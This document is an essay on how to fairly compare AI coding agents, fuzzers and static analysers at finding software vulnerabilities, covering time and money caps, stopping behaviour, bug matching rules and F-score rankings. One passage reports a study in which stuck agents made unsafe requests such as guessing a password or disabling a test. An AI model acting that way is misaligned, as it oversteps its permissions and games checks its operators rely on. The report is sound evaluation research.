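The two companies' whole-file results are not directly comparable because they gave the models different help and scored the runs differently. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in 3 of 3 runs for Fort and 2 of 8 for Semgrep. Nano-analyzer's prompts target memory errors in C and include worked examples, and Fort counted a run as a success if the bug was among the findings. Semgrep used a plain prompt and looked mainly at the first finding. If Semgrep had accepted any mention of the bug, Opus's score would have risen from 0 to 7 of 8.

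An independent test helps separate the effect of scope from luck. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran nano-analyzer on about 50 files around the FreeBSD bug, using two small open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Both had found the bug when given only the file containing it, but missed it in the wider run. Repeated runs suggested that the misses were due to bad luck rather than the larger scope. Gemma found the bug in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20B kept it as a valid finding in 11 of 14 further reviews.

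False alarms persisted. Gemma's wider run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings and GPT-OSS-20B's with 21. clearbluejar checked all 30 of Gemma's against the source code and found one real bug, which was not CVE-2026-4747. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to 5. When clearbluejar supplied the FreeBSD bug separately, this stage kept it in all five trials.

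## Time and money caps for agents that stop when they choose

Researchers limit how long an auditor may search as well as which files it may search. In the first version of the Veritas study, Zheng and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code two hours per audit. They described this as an upper-bound budget because the agents' stopping criteria are "not externally controllable". An agent could use the full two hours or stop on its own after ten minutes.

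### Caps, fixed running times and matched spend

A budget cap B is the most that a run may use, so the amount it does use, s, can be anything up to B (s ≤ B). With a fixed running time, every run lasts for the time the researchers set, so s = B. With matched spend, two tools use equal amounts, so s₁ = s₂, whatever the cap was.

An eight-hour cap gives all three when comparing two fuzzers, because both run until the timer stops them. With other tools, the same cap can leave spending very unequal.

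| Tool | What normally ends the run | Effect of doubling the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | The timer | Twice as much searching |
| Static analyser or binary scanner | It has applied all its checks | None, unless the timer had interrupted it |
| Agentic auditor with a fixed list of work, such as RepoAudit | It has worked through the list | None, unless the timer had interrupted it |
| Agentic auditor that directs itself, such as Claude Code | The agent decides that it has finished | None, if the agent had already stopped |

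A generous cap can look fair to a baseline but not help it if the baseline stops early. If an agent usually stops after 40 minutes, raising its cap from two hours to eight will rarely make a difference, while a fuzzer in the same study gets four times as long.

Veritas had no stated time limit, so its spending could grow with the number of candidates, but Codex and Claude Code had two hours for each program, whatever its size.

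### What each tool spent in the Veritas study

The later version of the study gives the average time and API cost (the model provider's charge) per candidate, and the average number of candidates. Multiplying the time and cost by the number of candidates gives an estimated total for each commit. Claude Code, for example, produced 26.64 candidates at 106.85 seconds and $0.77 each, or about 47 minutes and $21 in total.

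| Tool | Candidates per commit | Cost per candidate | Estimated time per commit | Estimated cost per commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-binary-skill | 7.43 | $1.27 | 31 minutes | $9 |
| RepoAudit | 24.79 | $0.46 | 2.2 hours | $11 |
| Claude Code | 26.64 | $0.77 | 47 minutes | $21 |
| CC-source-skill | 27.14 | $0.97 | 90 minutes | $26 |
| Codex | 5.43 | $5.09 | 97 minutes | $28 |
| Veritas, validating every candidate | 188.07 | $2.09 | 16 hours | $393 |

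The multiplication works only if Zheng and colleagues divided total cost by total candidates to get the cost per candidate. The first version of the study confirms this for Veritas, but there is no such check for the baselines. That version extrapolates the time and money needed to check all 2,633 candidates left after deduplication: 22.16 hours and $789.80 for Discover, plus 8.41 days and $4,738.80 for the Validator. Divided among 14 commits, that is 16 hours and $395 per commit, almost the same as the estimate in the table.

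The team spent less than that because it validated only 957 of the 3,967 candidates it had before removing duplicates. At the rates in the first version, the actual cost would have been about $210 per commit, still around ten times Claude Code's. The higher figure applies to a user who wants every candidate checked.

The hours are harder to compare than the dollars. Discover took about 1.6 of the 16 hours, but it ran on 50 parallel threads, so that could represent up to 79 hours of work on one thread. The Validator's share would shrink if several copies ran at once. Dollar costs avoid this problem but depend on each model's price and leave out the Slicer's processor time.

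The estimates also limit how many runs could have reached the two-hour cap. If Claude Code ran once on each commit, its 14 runs lasted about 11 hours in total, so at most five reached the cap. At least nine ended earlier, so a longer cap would not have changed them. Codex's 14 runs lasted about 23 hours, so anywhere from none to 11 could have reached the cap. The average alone is not enough to tell whether the cap made Codex miss any bugs.

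### Whether the extra spending explains Veritas's lead

The cost of one Veritas audit would pay for about 19 runs of Claude Code, 14 of Codex or 41 of CC-binary-skill. Whether those runs would find more bugs depends on why the first one missed them. If a run has probability p of finding a particular bug, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

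If each run has a 10% chance of finding a bug, 19 runs have an 86% chance of finding it at least once. If the chance per run is 1%, that falls to 17%, and a bug that the agent always misjudges will never be found. Claude Code's 7 bugs come from a single set of runs, so nobody knows which of its 13 misses it might find with more runs and which it would always misjudge.

The study's smaller programs allow a rough comparison at similar spending. In the first version, Discover costs about $0.10 per path examined, and validation about $1.80 per candidate. At those rates, Veritas spent about $24 on giflib, $32 on jhead and $48 on faad2, fairly close to the averages for Claude Code and Codex. It found all five bugs in these programs, while Claude Code and Codex each found three.

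On the other 15 bugs, Veritas leads Claude Code by 13 to 4. It usually spent much more on these, reaching about $670 for one version of libsndfile. The larger lead at higher spending is consistent with money explaining part of the result. But most of those programs are also larger, and an agent without a list of paths may struggle more in a large program however much it spends. Five bugs are too few to separate the two explanations, and the baselines' costs for each program are unknown.

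One objection to matching the spending is that Claude Code had up to two hours but stopped early on its own. The objection is fair when comparing products, because an ordinary user would get the same short run. It is weaker when comparing methods, because a user with $393 could start Claude Code again. A claim that Veritas makes better use of the money therefore has to be tested against repeated runs of Claude Code.

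### Cost per candidate

Zheng and colleagues report cost per candidate because a high total could mean either that a system spends a lot on each candidate or that it considers many of them. The measure helps locate the bottleneck in Veritas, where the Validator accounts for about 86% of the cost per candidate.

Cost per candidate is a misleading way to compare tools. Veritas costs less than half as much per candidate as Codex ($2.09 against $5.09), but about 14 times as much per commit. Veritas records a claim for each suspicious path, while Codex may drop many suspicions before it records one. A tool can also lower its cost per candidate by adding worthless candidates. If it spends $20 on four candidates, the average is $5, but spending another $4 on 96 bad guesses cuts the average to $0.24.

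Cost per bug found is closer to what a maintainer needs. Based on the estimates above for all 14 commits, the cost per bug is about $27 for RepoAudit, $41 for Claude Code, $77 for Codex and $306 for Veritas. Veritas found 11 more bugs than Claude Code for about $5,200 more, or roughly $470 for each additional bug. That could still be cheap for a serious vulnerability. These figures leave out the time people spend sorting through false reports, which would raise Claude Code's cost more than Veritas's.

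### Equal caps in the Code-Augur study

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with two other systems under the same caps. For each target, each system could use up to four hours and $100 of model charges, on 12 processor cores with 32 GB of memory. These limits follow the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the US government competition behind the larger of the study's two benchmarks.

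The two baselines were Claude Code and Atlantis, which won the competition's final. Atlantis relies mainly on fuzzers and on tools that calculate inputs for particular branches. It also uses language models to write starting inputs, choose targets and try to trigger suspected bugs. Luo and colleagues ran both baselines as packaged in a shared evaluation framework, so that their own prompt-writing could not affect the baselines' results. Atlantis therefore ran with the competition settings its developers had supplied.

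Every system ran with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. A system had to produce an input that triggers the bug. The table also counts new bugs, meaning reproducible crashes that were not on the list.

| System | Model | Known AIxCC bugs, of 39 | Known OSV bugs, of 24 | New bugs | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | Claude | 33 | 8 | 76 | $45.41 |
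| Atlantis | Claude | 25 | 9 of 22 | 31 | $73.90 |
| Claude Code | Claude | 32 | 10 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Code-Augur | DeepSeek | 29 | 9 | 62 | $2.19 |
| Atlantis | DeepSeek | 21 | 8 of 22 | 16 | $3.20 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek | 29 | 8 | 18 | $0.30 |

(Atlantis did not run on two OSV targets, each with one known bug.)

With Claude Sonnet, Claude Code found 42 of the 63 known bugs and Code-Augur found 41, at almost three times the cost. But Code-Augur found twice as many new bugs as Claude Code. Luo and colleagues add known and new bugs together, and on that measure Code-Augur beats the baselines by 34% to 63% on the AIxCC targets and by 61% to 370% on the OSV targets.

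A few projects account for much of this. With Claude Sonnet, 37 of Code-Augur's 50 new OSV bugs are in four versions of gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. Claude Code found no new bugs there, but 24 of its 26 are in assimp, a library for 3D models. Across both models, though, Code-Augur found new bugs in 12 of the 13 OSV versions, while Claude Code found them in 5.

Spending differed even though the caps were equal. With Claude Sonnet, it averaged 45%, 74% and 16% of the $100 allowed. Claude Code averaged $16.04 per audit, so at most about one of its runs in six can have reached the money cap. With DeepSeek, Claude Code's runs on all 36 targets would have cost about $11 in total, so the money cap had no effect on them. The four-hour limit could still have ended some runs.

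Two results suggest that higher spending does not fully explain Code-Augur's lead in total bugs. With DeepSeek, Code-Augur found 100 bugs at $2.19 per audit, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet found 80 at $16.04. Code-Augur's model charges were about a seventh as high, but it may have processed more text because DeepSeek is much cheaper. The charges also exclude processor time. Using 12 cores for four hours comes to 48 core-hours, which would cost $2.40 at five cents each, more than the DeepSeek charge.

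When Code-Augur judges code to be safe, it writes down the assumptions behind that judgement as checks, and a fuzzer tries to break them. Of the 117 bugs it found with Claude Sonnet, 45 came from broken checks, 18 from ordinary fuzzing crashes and 54 from the agent's reading of the code. More than half therefore came from checks and fuzzing, which Claude Code does not do by default. Claude Code might still have found some of those bugs if it had spent more time reading.

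Luo and colleagues may already have the data for a comparison at closer spending. They ran each system four times with DeepSeek and reported the average. Four Claude Code runs cost about $1.20 in total, still less than one Code-Augur run. They could test whether repetition closes the gap by pooling the distinct bugs from those four runs and comparing the total with a single Code-Augur run.

### Runs that end themselves and runs cut off by a timer

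How to interpret a missed bug depends on why the agent's run ended. Suppose an agent has two hours to audit a program with one known bug. If it chooses to stop after 50 minutes and reports nothing, it either never examined the faulty code or judged it safe, and a longer limit would not have changed the result. If it is still working when the two hours run out, it might have found the bug in the next ten minutes, so the miss may understate what the agent can do.

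| What ended the run | What a missed bug means | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared itself finished | This run failed to find it | Run the agent again, or change its instructions |
| The timer or money cap | The agent had not found it yet | Extend the cap and see whether the result changes |
| The tool completed its list of work | Its method missed the bug | Change the method or its settings |
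| A crash, lost connection or other fault | Little or nothing about the agent | Fix the fault and repeat the run |

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that repair software, separated runs that the agent ended voluntarily from those that reached a limit of 80 steps or broke down into repeated text without any action. A comparison of auditors should record how each run ended for each target. In the Veritas study, knowing how Codex's runs ended would show which of its 15 misses a longer cap might have changed.

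Researchers have to include runs that hit the cap in the main result, since removing them would reward a tool for being slow. A maintainer with two hours to spare gets nothing from a bug that the tool would have found in the third hour. Researchers can also rerun the cut-off cases with a longer cap and report both figures. They should extend the cap for every tool that reached it, including their own.

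A timer can also lose findings if an agent saves its report for the end. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its test of whether harmless decoys in source code distract agents from real vulnerabilities. Each agent is told to save every crashing input in its own folder as soon as a local server confirms the crash. Another program reruns the saved inputs after the session, so these bugs still count if the timer interrupts the agent.

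### Whether more time finds more bugs

The case for longer runs depends on an agent finding more when it has more time. Within one run this is nearly true by definition, since the list of findings can only grow unless the agent withdraws one. But a long run does not necessarily find more than a different, shorter run.

*Wake 5* (Gattermayer and Převrátil, 2026) describes an example from a real audit of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Wake is a framework for testing them. In two independent runs, an agent was asked to write tests for the contracts and use them to fuzz the code. Human auditors had spent 17 person-days on the same kind of work.

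| | Critical findings | High | Medium | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, longer run | 4 | 1 | 1 | 84 hours |
| Agent, shorter run | 5 | 3 | 2 | 28 hours |
| Human auditors, same method | 6 | 0 | 1 | 17 person-days |

The longer run lasted 84 hours, three times as long as the shorter one, and reported fewer findings in every category. This shows that hours are a bad measure of how thorough an audit was, but two runs on one project can't show that extra time does harm. The agent may have written a poor set of tests in the longer run and kept trying to fix it, which would explain both the length and the low count. If a study had run the agent only once, the agent's apparent ability would have depended heavily on which run it got.

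Agents can also keep running after their useful work is done. In one of the decoy study's runs, an agent searched OpenSC, a library for smart cards, until it reached the limit of 300 rounds. It had confirmed a crash by step 212, but at step 296 it only confirmed the same crash again, leaving its count of distinct crashes at one. This run would look thorough if a study reported only the budget used.

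How readily an agent stops depends strongly on the model. Chen and colleagues gave eight models ordinary repair tasks but broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In the cases that only outside help could fix, the agents had seen enough to know this after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls. 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps, but none of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra.

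When Chen and colleagues made a small change to the interface, adding a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. In ten other runs, the change made agents give up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts.

The agents could not complete these repair tasks, so the extra steps were bound to fail. In an audit, however, an agent can nearly always look at more code, and it has no passing test to show that the work is done. Still, the results suggest that the same cap can stop one model mid-search and have no effect on another. When a study compares agents that use different models, some of the difference in recall may come from persistence rather than skill at judging code.

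### Ways to make an agent use more of its budget

The simplest remedy is to restart the agent until the money or time runs out, then pool the findings. This gives the agent something close to matched spend without changing how it works. It also has costs:

- The new runs may repeat the same searches, so each one tends to add less than the one before.
- False alarms accumulate along with real bugs. Nineteen runs of Claude Code at the Veritas study's average would produce about 500 candidates, including duplicates.
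- The last run may not fit in the remaining budget. The researchers have to decide in advance whether to cut it off or leave the money unspent.

An agent could avoid some repetition if it had a record of what earlier runs tried. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system that keeps such a record. AFuzz starts each investigation from a different past bug and looks for new bugs with the same cause. Before testing an idea, it looks for earlier ideas about code within 20 lines in the same file. If it finds any, a small model checks whether the new idea repeats one of them. Park and Yun ran about 750 of 3,146 possible starting points on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, before reaching their budget, and reported 40 bugs, including three duplicates.

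Adding such a record to Claude Code would make restarts more efficient, but the baseline would no longer be the product that people use. Independent restarts are therefore better for comparing products. To compare methods, researchers could test the baseline with and without the record.

#### A stated goal and an outside timer

Researchers can tell an agent to keep going instead of restarting it. In the decoy study, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code's `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition. The instructions told it to find as many distinct crashes as possible until its time was nearly gone. A separate program stopped the session after three hours, and the session was also limited to 300 rounds. In each pair of runs, one with decoys and one without, the instructions and limits were the same.

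Under this protocol, the agent does not control the clock, but its running time can vary. The stated condition allowed the agent to finish either when the budget ran out or when it believed that no vulnerabilities remained. Both runs in a pair therefore had the same cap but could spend different amounts.

Removing the second option would force longer runs, but an agent that is not allowed to stop could fill the time with weak reports or repeat itself as the agent did on OpenSC. It might also try things its operators do not want. In the impossible repair tasks, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, came after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. Requiring confirmed crashes limits the harm from weak reports, because extra guesses don't count.

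#### Warnings as time runs out

AFuzz sends its agents reminders of the time left at 50%, 80% and 90% of a six-hour soft limit, then every five minutes until a hard limit ends the run at 12 hours. Park and Yun added the reminders because some agents fell into loops. When a conversation grew too long, the software shortened it, and the agent lost track of what it had done and repeated the work.

The warnings prompt the agent to wrap up, so they help with runs that would otherwise end without a report. They do not keep an agent from stopping after 40 minutes, and a warning at the halfway point could make a cautious agent finish sooner. To address early stopping, researchers would need a message that encourages the agent to continue. When the agent tries to finish, the software would state how much of the budget remains and ask it to examine code it has not yet covered. Both kinds of message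 change the agent's behaviour, so every agent in the comparison should receive them under the same rules.

#### Curves of bugs against time and money

A curve shows what each tool had found at every level of spending, so readers can compare the tools at whichever level matters to them, whereas the other remedies try to make spending equal. Gattermayer and Převrátil drew such curves against time for three fuzzers, Wake, Foundry and Echidna, which they tested on five artificial maze programs with 153 reachable faults. The fuzzers had found medians of 68, 61 and 61 faults after one hour, and 75, 71 and 70 after eight. The last seven hours raised the medians by only 7 to 10 faults, which a table of final figures would not show.

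The researchers also gave an agent the same mazes and let it write its own test program, which calculated the required inputs instead of guessing them. It found all 153 faults in each of five runs.

| All faults found after | What ended the run | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 minutes | The agent | 2 hours 18 minutes | $33.41 |
| 33 minutes | The operator | 33 minutes | $7.28 |
| 79 minutes | The operator | 2 hours 20 minutes | $26.89 |
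| 39 minutes | The agent | 3 hours 29 minutes | $45.94 |
| 34 minutes | The agent | 2 hours 38 minutes | $36.01 |

The second and fourth runs finished the task within six minutes of each other, but one cost over six times as much as the other. The operator stopped the cheaper run as soon as it finished, while the agent in the more expensive run continued for almost three hours with nothing left to find. Plotting faults found against money spent would separate the cost of finding the faults from the cost of stopping late. Gattermayer and Převrátil plotted results only against time, and their costs cover whole runs.

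To draw both curves, researchers need to record the time and money spent whenever a tool produces a finding. They can add the correct matches later. Each curve should end where the run ended, with different marks for runs the agent finished and runs the timer cut off. Extending the line to the full budget would imply that the agent kept looking and found nothing. Researchers should also plot several runs, since one curve can be as unrepresentative as one final score.

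For Veritas, the shape of the curve would depend on the order in which the Validator checks candidates. If the order is random and an average commit has one real bug among its 188 candidates, the Validator will check about half of them on average before confirming the bug. A better ranking could let it confirm the bug much earlier without changing the final recall.

The comparison could also reverse at low spending. Discover alone costs about $56 on an average commit, so Veritas would still be generating candidates at the $21 that Claude Code typically used. If Veritas still validated nothing until Discover was complete, it would have no confirmed bugs at $21, while Claude Code would already have delivered its report.

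## Matching reports to known bugs and counting false alarms

Every recall figure depends on someone deciding whether a report describes a known bug. This is hard because one tool may report a crashing input, another a warning at a line of code and another a written explanation.

### From a report to a listed bug

Researchers can rerun a crashing input under AddressSanitizer, which prints the type of fault and the call stack, the chain of functions active when the program stopped. If the stack agrees with the published crash for a listed bug, they count a match. They can also run the input on a version with the developers' fix, as CyberGym does. If the crash disappears, the input almost certainly triggered the bug that the fix removed.

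A warning from a rule-based tool includes a position and a type of fault, so researchers often compare its position with the code that developers changed to fix a known bug. For binary scanners, Zheng and colleagues first used a program that maps addresses in the binary to source function names.

An expert or a language model has to compare a written finding's explanation with a description of the known bug. Two careful readers may disagree about how much of the explanation must be right for the finding to count as a match.

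### One warning under three rules

Suppose developers fix `read_table` in `table.c` by changing `malloc(n)` to reserve four bytes per entry. The Clang Static Analyzer's optional warning about a huge memory request is on the same line but describes a different problem.

If researchers match by file, the warning counts as a detection because the fix changed `table.c`, and it would count even if they required the same line. If they match by crash stack, they have nothing to compare. If they match by annotated flow, they compare the warning with a record of where the attacker's data enters, how it travels, where it does damage and why. The warning fails this test because it does not mention that the loop writes more bytes than the program reserved.

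| Report | Same file | Same crash stack | Same annotated flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser warns of a huge memory request | Match | Nothing to compare | No match |
| Fuzzer supplies an input that causes the bad write | Match | Match | Match, once someone traces the cause |
| Agent explains that `malloc` counts bytes and the loop counts integers | Match | Nothing to compare without an input | Match |

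### Matching by file

Zhang and colleagues used the file rule in their audit of OpenClaw because a fix often moves a check into another function, so a correct warning may be some distance from the edited lines. They acknowledge that the rule can err in both directions, since a changed file may contain other risky code that triggers a warning, and the cause of a bug may be in a file that the fix didn't change.

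Some of the 66.8% recall on the later advisories is probably due to accidental matches. On the full repository, Semgrep with the added rules produced 3,473 warnings for 16,433 files. If no file had more than one warning, about a fifth of the files would have one, and a fix that touched three files would have about an even chance of including at least one file with a warning. Warnings tend to cluster, which lowers that chance, but files that handle security probably have more warnings, which raises it.

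Scanning the fixed files as well would help to separate warnings about the known bug from unrelated ones, since a warning that remains after the fix was probably about something else. This test would reject some correct warnings, because a rule may not recognise the check that the fix added. It would therefore give a lower estimate of recall, which could be reported alongside the published one.

The estimate of precision may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues spread their sample of 25 Semgrep warnings across the rules that had fired, and found 3 correct. They got the same result for CodeQL. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules for specific mistakes, and none came from the rules that fired most often. If each rule contributed a similar number of warnings to the sample, probably fewer than 12% of all 3,473 warnings are correct.

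### Matching by crash stack

Luo and colleagues required a triggering input for every bug, which ruled out guesses. They treated two unlisted crashes as the same bug if the top three locations in their call stacks matched. This rule is easy to automate, but it can count one mistake as several bugs if the mistake causes crashes in many places.

Their own case study of gpsd contains an example. The program stores satellites in an array with room for 184, and more than ten drivers copy the satellite count from incoming data. More than ten other functions loop over the array up to that count. If a driver accepts a count of 256, any of those functions could read past the end of the array, and each would produce a different stack trace. The developers first corrected the loop in one function. Four days later, they limited the count in about ten drivers.

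The same set of crashes can count as one bug or many, depending on the counting rule. This affects the study's results because most of Code-Augur's new OSV bugs with Claude Sonnet are in the four versions of gpsd. Some of these bugs may share a cause, and the same mistake may appear in more than one version. The rule is the same for all three systems, but it can inflate the total most for whichever system finds the most crashes. Grouping crashes by the fix that removes them would give a better count, but it would mean waiting for the fixes.

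### Matching by annotated flow

The Veritas study used the strictest of these rules. For tools that read source code, GPT-5.4 proposed matches between the reports and the annotated bugs, and four security experts reviewed the matches. Zheng and colleagues do not mention a review of the reports that GPT-5.4 left unmatched. If the model overlooked a correct report, the baseline lost a detection and gained a false positive. The experts could check for such errors in the results of the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, by reading their 210 unmatched reports from the seven program versions with full counts.

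Veritas also got no credit for the two matio bugs under this rule, because its reports were wrong about the object's size, though about nothing else. Under a file rule, Veritas would have scored 20 out of 20. The baselines would probably have scored higher too, and those with the most reports had the most chances of an accidental match.

### Two ways of counting false positives

Zheng and colleagues counted a baseline's report as a false positive if it matched none of the listed bugs. For Veritas, they counted false positives only after the Validator had tested Discover's candidates by running the program, so incorrect candidates that the Validator rejected did not count. The Validator could not check every candidate.

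| Part of the benchmark | Candidates from Discover | Candidates validated | False positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 program versions with 9 bugs | 623 | 623 | 0 |
| 7 program versions with 11 bugs | 3,344 | 334 | 2 |

The first row is good evidence that the Validator filters well. If the team had applied the baselines' rule to Discover's output instead, Veritas could have had up to 614 false positives in those seven versions, or fewer if several candidates described the same listed bug. Infer, the noisiest baseline, had 299.

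Counting after validation is reasonable, because the Validator is part of Veritas and a user would see only what it confirms. Codex and Claude Code could also build and test the programs before reporting. But the difference in rules matters when a tool finds a real bug that is not on the list. A baseline's report of such a bug automatically counts as a false alarm, while a Veritas candidate can pass validation because the program really makes the bad access.

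The second row supports a weaker conclusion. If the 334 candidates were a random sample, two false positives among them would imply about 20 among all 3,344, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 72. With 18 correct reports, Veritas's precision over the whole benchmark would be 90% if it had 2 false positives and about 47% if it had 20.

The comparison with the baselines also contains an error. Zheng and colleagues write that the baselines produced 10 to 617 false positives in the seven fully checked program versions, but neither end of that range matches their table. The highest total in the table is 299, and in the first version of the study the lowest totals are 0 for AFL++ and 21 for RepoAudit. The table's numbers are safer to use because it gives a figure for each program version, although Semgrep's seven entries add up to 79, not the printed total of 77.

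### Whether recall and false positives describe the same stage

Veritas's 90% recall and its two false positives may not describe the same finished system. In the second half of the benchmark, the Validator checked only a tenth of the candidates, yet the recall figure counts 9 of that half's 11 bugs as found. A random tenth would include the matching candidate for only about one of those nine, unless Discover had reported the same bug many times.

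The two matio failures help to explain this. Discover underestimated the object's size, and the Validator then confirmed that the program could write the number of bytes Discover had predicted. Those bytes still fitted inside the real object, so nothing crashed and Valgrind reported no error. With no evidence against the claim, the Validator accepted both reports, which became the two false positives.

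The misses therefore arose in Discover and the false positives in the Validator. Most likely, recall describes what Discover found and the false-positive count describes what remained after validation. A user who stops after Discover gets the 18 bugs among nearly 4,000 candidates. Running the Validator on all of them makes the list much shorter, but may also remove some of the 18, because the Validator can reject real bugs.

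The team may instead have deliberately included candidates related to the listed bugs. Both matio reports were among the 334 that the team validated, and a random tenth would include two particular candidates only about 1% of the time. If so, recall could apply to the whole system, but the sample would be a poor basis for estimating false positives among the other candidates. Running the Validator on one matching candidate for each of the 18 bugs would settle the question for about $32, at the study's rate of $1.80 per candidate.

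### Real bugs that nobody listed

The programs in the Veritas benchmark almost certainly contain bugs that are not on its list of 20. The list covers only out-of-bounds accesses, so if a source-code tool correctly reported a memory leak, the report would count as a false positive. This matters most for Infer, which looks for leaks and null pointers by default.

Codex's precision depends heavily on how many of its reports outside the list of known bugs are real. In the seven fully checked versions, it found three or four of the nine listed bugs and made 24 other reports, so its precision was between 11% and 14%. If six of those 24 reports described real bugs, its precision would be between 33% and 36%. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting reproducible crashes outside the list as new bugs. The rule for Veritas's baselines would have counted all 76 of the new bugs that Code-Augur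 found with Claude Sonnet as false positives.

Checking every unmatched report can take a lot of work, but a sample is often enough. Researchers could draw 30 unmatched reports from each tool, hide which tool made them, and ask experts to judge whether each describes a real bug. They could then give two precision figures, one based only on the list of known bugs and one corrected using the experts' judgements. Recall would still cover only the listed bugs.

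### Where the known bugs came from

A list of known bugs contains only what earlier searches found. If fuzzers found most of them, the list favours fuzzers. The bugs they found all have a triggering input and a visible crash, and the project probably has a working harness. These bugs don't include flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check. The advantage is smaller in a short test, because the original fuzzer may have needed months to find a bug that the baseline fuzzer has four hours to find.

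The Code-Augur study allows a rough comparison. The AIxCC organisers planted the bugs in the study's first benchmark. The OSV bugs in its second benchmark come with public crash data, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, probably found many of them. Atlantis relies mainly on fuzzing, while the other two systems depend more on an agent reading code. The table leaves out two OSV bugs in projects where Atlantis did not run.

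| System | Model | Planted bugs, of 39 | OSV bugs, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 10 |
| Code-Augur | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 7 |
| Atlantis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 8 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 7 |
| Code-Augur | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 8 |

With both models, Atlantis trails by seven or eight on the planted bugs but is about level on the OSV bugs. This is consistent with a bug's origin making a difference, but the two sets also differ in their projects and languages. One bug more or less would also change the order in the last column.

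Comparisons that use bugs left after years of fuzzing are biased against fuzzers. Luo and colleagues note that OSS-Fuzz was already testing all the OSV projects, so the new bugs that Code-Augur found there were not trivial. That is a fair argument about difficulty, but the earlier fuzzing had already removed the bugs it could find, so the rest were bound to be hard for similar fuzzers. It would be wrong to count them as new evidence against fuzzing. The same is true of static analysers in projects whose developers already use them and fix what they report.

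Zheng and colleagues took their bugs from mixed sources and required an input that triggers each one. If anything, this requirement should help AFL++, so a bug list biased against fuzzers is unlikely to explain its score of 2 out of 20. Recording who or what first found each bug, and reporting recall separately for each group, would let readers check for bias in either direction.

### How the choice of F-score changes a ranking

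Even with a sound list and a fair matching rule, researchers who want a single ranking have to decide how much a missed bug matters compared with a false alarm. A benchmark published in April 2026 ran 15 scanners on 26 Python repositories: three rule-based analysers, ten general language models acting as agents, and two specialised security scanners. Its ground truth has 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly report. It ranks the scanners by F3, one of a family of scores that combine precision and recall:

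F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The score weights precision and recall equally when β = 1 and gives recall nine times the weight of precision when β = 3. The leading scanner, Kolega.Dev, has 38.8% precision and 80.9% recall, which gives an F3 of 73.0 and an F1 of 52.4. The table shows recalculated values of both scores for ten of the scanners, with ranks out of 15.

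| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F3 (rank) | F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 73.0 (1) | 52.4 (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 51.7 (2) | 60.9 (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | 51.0 (3) | 60.1 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 47.7 (4) | 57.8 (3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 46.6 (5) | 54.3 (5) |
| GLM-5 | 75.3% | 43.9% | 45.8 (6) | 55.5 (4) |
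| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 17.7 (12) | 18.9 (13) |
| Snyk | 28.2% | 16.7% | 17.4 (13) | 21.0 (12) |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | 60.5% | 7.7% | 8.4 (14) | 13.7 (14) |
| SonarQube | 61.1% | 6.5% | 7.1 (15) | 11.8 (15) |

Under F1, Kolega.Dev falls from first place to sixth, behind five general models. This contradicts the benchmark write-up's claim that specialised scanners lead general models, and general models lead rule-based tools, whichever score one uses. The claim also does not fit the other specialised scanner, GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, which ranks 14th under both scores and examines only three to five categories of threat per repository.

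The case for favouring recall is that a missed vulnerability can do far more harm than the time lost to a false alarm. A moderate preference for recall is enough to rank Kolega.Dev first, since it leads at any β above about 1.3. The published percentages imply that Kolega.Dev found about 547 vulnerabilities and raised about 860 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet found about 337 and raised about 90. Each extra vulnerability Kolega.Dev found came with between three and four extra false alarms.

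The benchmark's 26 repositories are teaching and competition programs with deliberate vulnerabilities, about one for every 30 lines. In a mature project with far fewer bugs, a scanner with the same rate of false alarms per line would have much lower precision. Opus completed only 19 of the 26 repositories, and the benchmark counts the vulnerabilities in the other seven as missed. If vulnerabilities are spread evenly across the repositories, Opus's recall on the 19 it completed was about 62%.

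### Ties between researchers and the winning tool

Kolega.Dev hosts the benchmark's dashboard on its website and the code in its GitHub account. The write-up also describes Kolega.Dev as optimised for F3, the score that decides the ranking. Its list of limitations and threats to validity does not mention these ties. The ties do not show that the results are false, and anyone can recalculate the ranking from the public labels, raw outputs and scoring program. But the company had an interest in the choice of repositories, the labels and the score, and recalculating F1 checks only the choice of score. An independent group would need to relabel a sample of the code without knowing what each scanner had reported.

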